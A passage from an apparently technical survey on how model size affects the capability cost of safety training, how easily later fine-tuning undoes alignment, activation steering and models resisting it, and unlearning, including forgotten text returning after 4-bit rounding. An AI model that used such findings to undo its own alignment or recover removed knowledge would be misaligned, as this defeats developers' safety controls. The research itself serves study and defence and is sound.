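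In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 carefully selected safety examples to fine-tune five models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained to imitate its large reasoning model R1. The average score on five reasoning tests changed by −1.2 points at 1.5B, −3.0 at 7B, −1.1 at 8B, −1.4 at 14B and +1.3 at 32B. Only the largest model improved, but most of these differences could be noise. One of the five tests, the AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so two more or fewer correct answers on it change the average by 1.3 points. The 32B model also needed less change because it started out safer. Its rate of safe responses rose by 27.7 points, compared with 54.5 for the 1.5B model.

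Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both studied DeepSeek's 32B model, so their results can be used to compare training recipes at a fixed size. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the model lost 15 points after training on DirectRefusal and 1 point after SafeChain, but gained 5 after STAR-1. The two teams tested it separately, and Huang and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, so the training data may not account for the whole difference.

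*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering six sizes of Qwen3. The main experiments went up to 8B and all used LoRA. In the paper's own method, the model receives an instruction to refuse a harmful request and writes a refusal with its reasoning. A filter removes unsafe answers, and the model then trains on the rest without the instruction. The table compares this method with SafeChain. The unsafe score averages the rate of harmful answers on three tests and the rate of needless refusals on a fourth, so lower is better.

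| Qwen3 | Reasoning before | Change after SafeChain | Change after own answers | Unsafe score before | Unsafe score after own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 45.0 | −5.1 | −1.0 | 48.2 | 29.7 |
| 1.7B | 64.9 | −3.9 | −0.5 | 35.3 | 17.4 |
| 4B | 74.5 | −0.5 | +2.7 | 22.6 | 5.1 |
| 8B | 76.1 | +2.6 | +2.3 | 19.6 | 4.5 |
| 14B | 82.6 | −3.5 | −0.4 | 17.4 | 3.0 |
| 32B | 82.7 | −2.9 | +0.2 | 19.7 | 5.6 |

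Up to 8B, the SafeChain results follow the pattern Bai and colleagues found, in which the capability loss from safety training shrinks as models grow and then becomes a gain. But the loss returns at 14B and 32B. The 8B model gained overall, but its AIME score fell by 4 points, while its scores on GPQA and grade-school mathematics each rose by more than 7. All six safety methods that Lee and colleagues tried raised the 8B model's GPQA score by at least 7 points. Safety training is unlikely to have taught the model that much science, so its original score probably understated its knowledge.

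On AIME, where guessing is nearly useless, SafeChain lowered scores at all four sizes up to 8B, by 56%, 22%, 8% and 6% of the starting score from smallest to largest. Larger models kept a greater share of this ability, much as in Harmon and colleagues' data. SafeChain was still a poor tradeoff, because it also made the unsafe score worse at 1.7B, 4B and 8B.

Training on the model's own answers comes close to a matched-effect comparison, since the unsafe score fell by 14 to 19 points at every size. Reasoning never fell by more than a point, probably because this training keeps the KL divergence small, so there was hardly any reasoning loss for scale to reduce. Training on another model's answers can lower reasoning much more, even when the two models are similar in size. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on answers from a similarly sized DeepSeek model, its reasoning score fell by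 22.6 points.

LoRA may also have kept the capability losses small. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and largely preserved their reasoning at all three sizes tested. The largest model, at 14B, still got slightly worse at programming, while a 7B model improved.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) uses "safety tax" differently, to mean how much more often a model refuses sensitive questions than harmless ones. Across 17 aligned models, this gap had almost no correlation with model size (0.17, p = 0.52). In the two model families that the study followed through successive stages of alignment training, the gap grew with each further stage.

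Together, these studies don't show that the capability loss from alignment training generally shrinks as models grow. They do show that a 32B model can lose a lot of capability when the training recipe is badly chosen, while a 0.6B model trained with a well-chosen recipe can lose little.

### How easily later training undoes alignment

Developers also want alignment to survive later fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that aligned models tend to return to their pretrained behavior and that larger models do so more readily. They call this property elasticity.

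Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on a token that the model gives probability p, so better prediction means shorter files. A model with limited capacity has to decide which text to compress well. Saving a little on every token of a huge dataset shortens the total more than saving a lot on a tiny one. When new data arrive, the best compromise therefore sacrifices the small dataset first. Let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the alignment data. Ji and colleagues derive that, up to a constant factor,

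rate of worsening on D₂ = k × rate of worsening on D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

With 2 trillion pretraining tokens and 200 million alignment tokens, the ratio k between them is 10,000. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The derivation assumes that the model fits the pretraining, alignment and new data at once, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. The ratio k also does not include the number of parameters. The theory could explain why alignment is fragile, but it predicts greater fragility in larger models only if they had more pretraining data relative to their alignment data.

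The evidence on size comes from an experiment in which Ji and colleagues trained Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, either writing positive film reviews or answering safely. They then trained each model on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behavior. In the larger models, the desired behavior declined faster at first and more slowly later. Checkpoints of another model, TinyLlama, showed the same pattern when pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens, which fits the role of k.

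A separate experiment does not show a size trend. Ji and colleagues saved successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that training a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse. They take this as evidence that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. This asymmetry was smaller in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B in five of nine comparisons. They leave measuring whether elasticity increases with parameter count to future work.

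The Qwen result has at least three possible explanations. Alignment may be shallow, changing little beyond the model's first reaction to a request. It may be separable, meaning that training can add or remove the disposition without affecting what the model knows. Or larger models may learn more from each example, including examples of bad behavior.

The simplest explanation is that larger models learn faster, and the experiment does not rule it out. Every size received the same number of opposing examples, so a model that learns quickly would show a steep early decline and then level off once it had little good behavior left to lose. Ji and colleagues describe the larger models as responding more strongly to both positive and negative data. To test elasticity, they could also have trained the aligned models toward an unrelated third behavior. If larger models returned to their old behavior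 faster but learned the third one no faster, learning speed could not be the whole explanation.

Easy reversal also doesn't show whether a change is shallow or separable, because either kind would be easy to reverse. Making or reversing a separable change should leave other abilities intact, but Ji and colleagues did not report general ability before and after. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds support in selected models for the idea that later training changes refusals more readily than broader knowledge. But it cautions that a localized refusal mechanism does not show that safety as a whole is only an added filter.

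Lee and colleagues' method offers some evidence for separability. Their reasoning models often complied with harmful requests, but telling them to refuse was usually enough to get a safe answer. The filter rejected 4.8% of these answers from Qwen3-0.6B and only 0.2% from Qwen3-8B. The models could therefore produce a reasoned refusal even where they did not do so by default. However, being told to refuse makes the task easy, and the results do not show that the refusals would survive further training.

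Resistance to hostile prompts is another kind of durability. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and safety, although in most open model families, larger models tended to be more vulnerable to attacks. Developers chose each model's alignment training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

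## Steering larger models: effect, damage and recovery

Steering doesn't change a model's parameters, so it cannot make the model forget anything, and any damage ends when the developer stops adding the vector. While the vector is in place, however, the model may answer less accurately or write less coherently. The claim that larger models tolerate more steering runs together three properties:

- Steerability is how much the intended behavior moves for a given steering strength.
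- Steering tolerance is how much steering a model can take before its other abilities degrade.
- Steering resistance is a model's return to its original task while the developer is still steering it.

Suppose a developer adds a flattery vector to a small model and a large one, and only the large one still writes good answers. The large model may be more tolerant, meaning that it flattered just as much but kept its other abilities. It may be less steerable and have hardly flattered at all. Or it may have started with flattery and then returned to answering the question. Only in the first case did the developer get the same change with less damage to other abilities.

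### What a steering coefficient means

Several studies of steering and size use contrastive activation addition, the method that Panickssery and colleagues applied to Llama 2. Given n pairs of answers, the steering vector at one layer is

v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the answer in pair i that shows the behavior, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the opposite answer. The developer then replaces the activation x at each token of the reply with

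x′ = x + αv

The coefficient α sets the steering strength. At α = 1, the activation moves by the average gap between activations for the two kinds of answer. That gap may be large or small relative to the activations, whose size also differs between models and layers. The same α can therefore change the activations slightly in one model and greatly in another.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, also reports relative strength, which divides the length (norm) of the added vector by r, the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer:

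η = ‖αv‖ / r

Suppose v has a length of 6 in two models, and a typical activation has a length of 60 in the small model and 180 in the large one. A coefficient of 2 then gives a relative strength of 0.2 in the small model and about 0.07 in the large one. The large model would need a coefficient of 6 to reach 0.2.

This difference alone could make the large model look both harder to steer and more tolerant. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures steerability as the slope of the best-fitting straight line through average behavior plotted against the coefficient. Let k = ‖v‖/r, so that η = kα for positive α, and suppose that behavior and damage both depend only on η. The slope is then proportional to k. If capability starts to fail at a relative strength of η*, it starts to fail at a coefficient of η*/k. In the example, k is a third as large in the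 large model, which therefore appears a third as steerable and three times as tolerant. But the two models respond identically to the same relative strength, and their behavior has changed by the same amount when damage begins.

Relative strength is also an imperfect unit. Much of an activation's length may lie in directions unrelated to the behavior, so the same η can disturb two models differently. Comparing damage at matched effect avoids this problem because it doesn't use the coefficient. So does comparing the largest effect each model can reach within a loss budget.

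### Steering within a loss budget

Raj used loss budgets on four chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). Steering each model on seven behaviors, such as sycophancy and refusal, in two directions each gave 56 cases. For each case, Raj picked the layer where steering moved the behavior most, then chose the coefficient with the largest effect that kept the loss on each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If no coefficient qualified, the model stayed unsteered. Raj then tested these fixed choices on new questions. A setting survived if it still moved the behavior and stayed within the budget.

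| Loss budget | Cases with some steering | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The settings' effect on behavior was more dependable than their effect on capability. The average shift was 12.5 percentage points on the questions Raj used to choose the settings and 12.4 on the new ones. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still shifted the behavior, but most failed the capability check.

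Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at this budget may partly reflect a cautious test, which required the lower end of a confidence interval, rather than the measured loss, to stay within the budget. Suppose that, out of 1,500 questions, steering corrected 75 wrong answers and made 75 right answers wrong. Accuracy would not change, but the lower end of the interval for the change in accuracy would still be roughly 1.5 points below zero, so the setting would fail a 1-point budget.

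Settings that met the 3-point budget could still damage abilities the budget didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, fell by 10.2 points on average, but Raj used only 64 of its questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy loss, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia text, which means the loss rose by about 0.06 nats. The loss tended to rise more at higher relative strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

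The shift in behavior also didn't always carry over from two-option questions to free writing. Steering for or against sycophancy moved the written answers in the intended direction, but steering against hallucination slightly increased it, as did steering for it.

Raj chose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters partly to keep size from driving the differences, so the results don't show whether a larger model could change more within the same budget. Even at nearly equal size, the average shift in behavior was about 17 points in Llama 2 and 16 in Mistral, but only 9 in Llama 3.1 and 8 in Qwen2.5. The best layers were roughly 35% to 52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models and about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5. Someone comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another could easily mistake such differences for an effect of size. Repeating the procedure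 on several sizes from one family would directly test whether larger models can change more for the same loss of capability.

### Does steering have less effect in larger models?

The best-known evidence that larger models are harder to steer comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They built a refusal vector for the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 chat models, added or subtracted it at one layer at a time, and recorded how much the probability of choosing the refusing answer changed. The largest change found at any layer shrank with size. They fitted the formula

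y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where y is this peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so almost the whole decline comes between the two smaller models.

The close fit is weak evidence for the shape of the relationship, because a curve with three adjustable constants can pass exactly through almost any three points that steadily fall. The curve also gives impossible results outside the range of the data. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it predicts a change of 1.66, but a probability cannot change by more than 1.

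Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it enters. There are two simpler explanations for their result. If a larger model already refused more often, steering might have had less refusal left to add. They did find that steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it at every size, which they attribute to safety training that had already pushed the models toward refusal. The larger models might also have been steered at a lower relative strength, since the researchers left scaling up the vector to future work.

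Results from a newer model family favor the second explanation. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steered Llama 3 8B and 70B with coefficients from −10 to 10. The intended behavior increased up to a coefficient of about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model. At a coefficient of 1, the 70B model would have looked much less steerable than the 8B model, even though both reached the same peak. If Llama 2 behaves the same way, the decline that Ali and colleagues found would mostly reflect the size of the coefficient.

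*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports the opposite trend in five Pythia models. The number of "steerable" concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 2.8 billion, then stayed at 9 at 6.9 billion. The concepts were simple contrasts, such as Europe versus Asia or metal versus wood. A concept counted as steerable if, at some layer, applying the model's output matrix to the activations gave the correct next word on more than 10% of prompts, so the counts don't measure steering directly. This accuracy predicted the actual effect of steering well at 6.9 billion parameters (rank correlation 0.86) but much less well at 160 million (0.42).

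Billa did steer the models too, and measured the average rise in the probability of the target word:

| Pythia model | "Steerable" concepts | Average effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

The smallest model responded least, but the 410M model responded as much as the 6.9B one. The count may grow with model size partly because larger models have learned more facts. A model that hasn't learned which continent a country is in would score badly on this test even if it were easy to steer. Billa found that when Gemma 2 2B went on to answer wrongly, the correct word could rarely be read from its activations.

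*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), a later comparison, also found no detectable trend in steerability with size among Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Steering still had a statistically clear effect in all five larger models it tested, from 24 to 72 billion parameters, so steering doesn't simply stop working in models this large. The effect was 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B but 4.9 in Qwen3 32B and 4.5 in a 70B Llama, on the same scale. These models come from different families and the experiment tried only a few steering strengths, so the gap between them isn't evidence about size.

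Truthfulness steering also worked in models of up to 65 billion parameters, though with a side effect. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) steered the original LLaMA models toward truthful answers, and steered more strongly when it estimated that the current activation was less truthful. The paper tested this method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The combined score is the share of answers that are true multiplied by the share that are informative. The last column, added here to the paper's results, gives the informative share, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truth score.

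| LLaMA | True answers | Combined score | Implied informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 43.2% → 54.2% | 39.5% → 46.6% | 91% → 86% |
| 13B | 51.3% → 67.0% | 43.4% → 46.0% | 85% → 69% |
| 33B | 52.0% → 65.2% | 42.8% → 49.6% | 82% → 76% |
| 65B | 58.1% → 72.3% | 48.8% → 50.4% | 84% → 70% |

Steering raised the share of true answers by 11 to 16 points at every size, and the smallest model gained least. But the 13B and 65B models also became much less informative, which cancelled most of their gain in the combined score. A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, and Wang and colleagues found that replies such as "I have no comments" became more common as models grew. When prompts had no solved examples, these replies kept steering methods from scaling effectively beyond 7B. The results in the table come from prompts with solved examples, and there the loss of informativeness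 has no steady trend with size, since the 33B model lost far less than the 13B.

These results don't establish that larger models are less steerable. The clearest decline comes from one behavior in one model family, and unequal steering doses across model sizes could have produced it.

### Do larger models take less damage?

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why steering does damage. In normal use, a model's activations stay within a limited region that its later layers can process reliably. A small push along the behavior's direction changes the behavior while keeping the activations near that region, but a larger push moves them outside it, and the later layers can no longer turn them into sensible text.

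They separate the two effects by comparing a pair of answers to the same question. If the model gives probability P₊ to the answer that shows the behavior and P₋ to its opposite, then

preference = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Suppose steering lowers the probability of the answer that shows the behavior from 3% to 0.9%, and the probability of the other sensible answer from 1% to 0.1%. The odds in favor of the behavior rise from 3:1 to 9:1, but the probability of giving either sensible answer falls from 4% to 1%. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, preference at first rose in proportion to the steering coefficient and then leveled off. Utility was highest when the coefficient was near zero and fell as it moved in either direction. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the strength of LoRA and other parameter updates.

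On this account, a larger model would tolerate steering better if its behavior could change further before its activations left their usual region. The experiments cover only two models of similar size, so they don't test this.

Hao and colleagues conclude that steering damages larger models less. They steered Llama 3 8B and 70B on 540 new questions and had an unsteered copy of the 70B model rate the coherence of the answers. As the steering coefficient moved away from zero, coherence fell much faster in the 8B model. They suggest that larger models learn more robust representations, which tolerate unfamiliar activations better.

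This comparison uses the same coefficients for both models, and Hao and colleagues describe the 70B model's behavior curve as looking like the 8B curve stretched sideways. The stretch is roughly a factor of three, judging by where the intended behavior stops increasing. If dividing the 70B model's coefficients by three would line up both its behavior and its coherence with those of the 8B model, then both models lose the same amount of coherence for a given change in behavior, and the 70B model only appears more tolerant because steering is measured by coefficient. The 70B model would be more tolerant only if its coherence curve were stretched by more than its behavior curve. Hao and colleagues leave the ratio between the vector's length and the activations' length to future work, so their experiment doesn't settle whether the larger model is more tolerant.

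The coherence ratings also can't be used to compare how much coherence the two models lose for the same change in behavior, because steering made no obvious difference to the intended behavior in either model on the new questions. The ratings show only how much a given coefficient damaged coherence.

On MMLU, the same study points the other way. Hao and colleagues steered both models with a coefficient of 2, using vectors built from different numbers of answer pairs, and recorded the change in score relative to the unsteered model:

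| Answer pairs behind the vector | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 55 | +3.2% | −7.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

Negative numbers here must be losses, although the caption's label, "degradation," could suggest the opposite. According to the text, more pairs lead to less degradation, and 89 pairs worked best for the 8B model and 55 for the 70B. Each model's number is highest at that pair count. With enough pairs, the 8B model improved slightly, while the 70B model still lost 7% to 8% of its score.

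Rescaling the coefficients would widen this gap. A coefficient of 2 takes the 8B model to about its peak effect but the 70B model only part of the way. If the larger model changed less and still lost more capability, it would presumably also lose more when both are steered to the same effect.

One reason for caution is that the vectors come from pairs of answers labeled (A) and (B). A vector built from a single pair contains the difference between the two letters as well as the difference in behavior, so it could push a model toward one letter on every MMLU question. Averaging over many pairs should cancel this out if each letter goes with the behavior about equally often. This bias might explain the large losses with one pair, but it is less likely to explain the loss that remains with 89 pairs. Another reason for caution is that the MMLU development set has only 285 questions.

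The coherence and MMLU results don't necessarily conflict, since a model can presumably keep writing coherently while answering more multiple-choice questions wrong. But together they don't support a general claim that the 70B model tolerates more steering.

Comparisons between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 are no clearer. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, tried four steering methods on nine goals, such as sounding angry or talking about weddings. Three of the methods use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. The score was a rating of the behavior multiplied by a rating of coherence, both from 0 to 1. From 2B to 9B, the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.27 for contrastive activation addition and from 0.14 to 0.23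 for steering with a single feature. It fell from 0.37 to 0.35 for a third method and from 0.47 to 0.40 for the researchers' own.

Because the score multiplies behavior change by coherence, it can't show how much each contributed. A score of 0.25 could come from a model that is halfway to the target and half coherent, or from one that is fully coherent but only a quarter of the way there. Soo and colleagues measured broader damage only in the 2B model. Its MMLU accuracy held up until a steering strength of about 50, dropped sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. That is far below chance, so at high strengths the model had probably stopped giving usable answers and its accuracy no longer reflected what it knew.

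Yang and colleagues tested the same two Gemma models and found that no steering method beat a carefully written prompt at either size without causing extra damage. The trade-off therefore still exists at 9B, though this result doesn't show whether it improves with scale.

In both Gemma comparisons, the relative depth of the intervention also changes with model size. Soo and colleagues steered at layer 12 in each model, which is 46% of the way through the 2B model but 29% through the 9B. Yang and colleagues used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% through the 9B. Since the best depth differed even among Raj's similarly sized models, a fixed layer number could favor either size.

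Rotating activations avoids part of the problem with coefficients, because a rotation changes an activation's direction without changing its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotated activations through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees, and accuracy on a set of short benchmarks mostly held steady and sometimes improved. The paper attributes a drop at certain angles to interference from other features in the same plane, and says smaller models are more prone to this. If so, larger models would have a real advantage in tolerating steering, because they would keep the target behavior more separate from other features. Measuring behavior and accuracy at each angle, in several sizes of one model family, could test this.

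### Recovery while steering continues

Some models drift off topic under steering and then correct themselves. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward the topic of body positions. The model began to explain standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant answer. The second attempt still included a stray reference to optics, presumably because the steering vector was still in place.

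To measure how often this happens, they gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered the models toward unrelated features from sparse autoencoders. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response wherever the model explicitly started over and scored every attempt from 0 to 100. A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 3.8% of responses. It started over in 7.4%, and about half of those restarts led to a better answer. Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 each recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 responses.

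McKenzie and colleagues controlled steering strength better than most studies of steering and model size. They adjusted it separately for each feature in each model, aiming for an average first-attempt score of 30, compared with about 90 without steering, so the models started out roughly equally derailed. When they used one strength for all features in the 70B model, recoveries never rose above about 1.0% of responses, because that strength was too high for some features and too low for others.

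They still steered the models at different depths, 41% of the way through the 70B model and 59% of the way through the 8B model, which left 47 layers after the intervention in the larger model and 13 in the smaller one. They chose the earlier layer for the 70B model because recovery was clearer there, and they suspect that the extra layers help the model correct itself. The 70B model also comes from a later release than the 8B and may have had different training. They state that they cannot separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training because they tested one large model from one family.

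Follow-up experiments on the 70B model separate recovery into two parts, starting over and succeeding on the new attempt. To test whether the model must detect the steering itself to start over, the researchers had an unsteered copy continue off-topic text from steered responses. The copy started over in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did on the same requests, and about 95% of its new attempts succeeded. Reading its own off-topic text is apparently enough to make the model start over, while continued steering makes the new attempt worse.

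It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a recovery. Under steering, its text scored 8.7 for relevance when it started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued relevant text written without steering, and 54.5 after a natural recovery. Having relevant text to continue therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement after a recovery. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from internal features that counteract the steering vector. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas switching off random features did not reduce them.

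Instructions and training both affect how often a model starts over. Telling the 70B model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction had larger effects in larger models. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples of self-correction made it start over more often but did not improve its success rate. An 8B model can therefore learn to start over, so a low restart rate in small models doesn't prove that they are too small to do it.

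McKenzie and colleagues suggest their results are consistent with the weaker steering effect that Ali and colleagues found in larger Llama 2 models. But Ali and colleagues measured the probability of a single multiple-choice answer, so the models had no chance to write something irrelevant, notice it and start again. Explicit recovery therefore can't have caused the weaker effect, although some process in the later layers that doesn't show in the output might have.

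Recovery could still distort other measurements of steerability and tolerance. If a model starts over halfway through a response, a rating of the whole response will show less of the steered behavior and perhaps better quality, even though the vector did its full damage at first. Restarts at a rate of 3.8% would hardly change an average, but a rate of 14.8% might. Recovery could also undo steering that a developer wants, such as a vector that makes a model more honest. McKenzie and colleagues steered only toward irrelevant topics, and they leave open whether models also recover from steering toward honesty or harmful content.

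## Unlearning and editing, by model size

Unlike steering, unlearning and editing aim to permanently change a model's knowledge. Forgetting, a side effect of fine-tuning, is the goal of unlearning, so the capability cost is any forgetting beyond the target.

### What clean unlearning requires

Unlearning is clean if the resulting model passes three tests:

- The target is gone. The model can't state it even when someone rephrases the question or approaches it from another direction.
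- Retained ability is intact, including knowledge of things closely related to the target.
- The target doesn't return easily when somebody trains the model further.

Unlearning should remove the target knowledge and preserve the model's other capabilities, so a model that answers every question with gibberish meets only the first requirement. If a model has only learned to refuse questions about the target, it may appear to have lost the knowledge until a little more training removes the refusal.

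Most unlearning methods look for parameters θ that minimize

L_forget(θ) + λ × L_retain(θ)

The forget loss falls as the model performs worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises as the model performs worse on the retain set or as its predictions there drift from the original model's. Raising λ protects more of the retained material but usually leaves more of the target in place, so it moves the model along its trade-off curve.

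The simplest forget loss is the log-probability of the answers to be forgotten. Minimizing it is ordinary training in reverse, which researchers call gradient ascent. It has no natural stopping point, because the model can go on lowering the probability of an answer it would already never give, and this damages everything else. Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less hard as it succeeds. The push is proportional to

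1 / (1 + e^(−βr)), where r = ln(current probability of the answer / original probability)

With β = 0.4, this factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.018 once the answer has become 22,000 times less likely. SimNPO, a variant, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length.

### Unlearning in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

The most direct study of size is *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, by Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, then made each model unlearn a tenth of it. They scored recall from 0 to 1 by the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one, on both the original questions and paraphrases.

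Before unlearning, recall improved with model size more on the original questions than on the paraphrases. It grew roughly as N^0.269 on the original questions and N^0.111 on the paraphrases, where N is the number of parameters. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so these exponents imply that its score is about 2.0 times as high on the original questions and 1.3 times as high on the paraphrases.

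The researchers then applied SimNPO and their own method, MASC. At each position in an answer from the forget set, MASC compares the original next token with its most likely alternatives and lowers its probability only if it still dominates them. Training stops once the original token dominates at a small enough share of positions. In the main TOFU experiment, a token counted as dominant if it had more than 70% of the combined probability of itself and its ten most likely alternatives, and the limit was 47.5% of positions. A 40-token answer that meets this limit has at least 21 tokens with a probability of 0.7 or less, so the model reproduces the whole answer with a probability of at most 0.7²¹, or about 0.06%. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that this bound doesn't cover paraphrased answers.

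This kind of stopping rule suits comparisons between model sizes because each model trains until it reaches a similar result, however many steps that takes. The table shows the smallest and largest models. The scores after unlearning come from the fitted curves, with MASC listed first and SimNPO second.

| Score | 0.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions, before any training on the authors | 0.198 | 0.425 |
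| Original questions, after unlearning | 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.38 |
| Paraphrased questions, before any training on the authors | 0.198 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrased questions, after unlearning | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.29 / 0.35 |
| Retained utility, after unlearning | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.62 |

Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves about the same amount of the target at every model size, while larger models keep more utility. The curves for the forget set fit loosely, so they are better evidence that the amount left is roughly stable than that it follows any particular trend.

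Two models with equal scores on the forget set may not have unlearned it equally well. The 7B model scored 0.425 on the original questions before it had seen any of the authors, presumably because a sensible guess shares many words with the right answer. After unlearning, it scored about the same or slightly lower, while the 0.5B model ended at nearly twice its initial score. Some of that rise must come from the answer style that both models learned from the retained authors, but some could come from facts that the small model never unlearned. Training a fresh model of each size on only the retained authors would help distinguish the two. A Llama 2 7B model trained this way scored 0.40 on the forget set, and a 0.5B model might well score lower.

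The difference in utility is also hard to interpret, because the larger model probably had higher utility before unlearning. The paper doesn't report utility by size before unlearning, but its other results allow a rough estimate. The models learned the retained and forgotten authors in the same training, so recall of both should have grown with size at about the same rate, making it 1.3 to 2.0 times as high in the 7B model as in the 0.5B. After unlearning, the 7B model had about 1.5 times the utility of the 0.5B, which is what one would expect if unlearning had removed the same proportion of utility at every size. The estimate can't exclude a real benefit from size, however, because the utility score combines several results and may not track recall.

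A model's utility score can rise while its retained knowledge declines. On Llama 2 7B, MASC raised the utility score from 0.628 to 0.666, but word overlap on questions about the retained authors fell from 0.981 to 0.899. None of the methods tried on that model came close to passing TOFU's forget-quality test. MASC did best, with an average p-value of 0.0000003, so the unlearned model was still easy to distinguish from one never trained on the forgotten authors.

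### Real text and the return of forgotten material

The TOFU benchmark uses invented authors, and models learn about them shortly before having to forget them. MUSE, another benchmark, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, but it also starts from models fine-tuned on the text. Di Gennaro and colleagues ran MUSE on two models with 7 billion parameters, one for each kind of text. The unlearning method MASC lowered knowledge of the retained material from 69.1 to 65.3 for books but from 54.9 to 23.1 for news. On news, it also pushed knowledge of the forgotten material well below that of a model trained without it (19.4 against 32.6), so the method removed too much. The loss of retained knowledge was more than eight times as large for news as for books, even though the models were the same size.

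The same experiments also checked whether the forgotten text comes back when the model's parameters are rounded. Developers often store each parameter in 4 bits to save memory, and this rounding can wipe out the small changes that unlearning made. On the benchmark's measure of how much of the text the books model reproduces, the model scored 99.7 before unlearning, 0 after SimNPO, and 71.3 once it was rounded. With MASC, the score stayed at 0.9 after rounding. SimNPO had therefore hidden most of the text rather than removed it, which the ordinary test without rounding did not detect.

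It's unclear how model size affects this kind of recovery. If a larger model needs a smaller change to each parameter to stop giving an answer, rounding the parameters might restore more of the answer. If larger models learn more from each example, which is one explanation for Ji and colleagues' results, they might also relearn a deleted fact faster during further training.

Knowledge from pretraining is probably harder to remove cleanly, at any model size, than the fictional author profiles in TOFU. A well-known fact appears in many pretraining documents, and a model can often infer it from other facts. A larger model knows more of those other facts and is better at inference, so a developer might have to remove more from it to make the target unrecoverable. That would raise the capability cost, and a benchmark of isolated, recently learned facts would not measure the increase.

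### Different trends in different families

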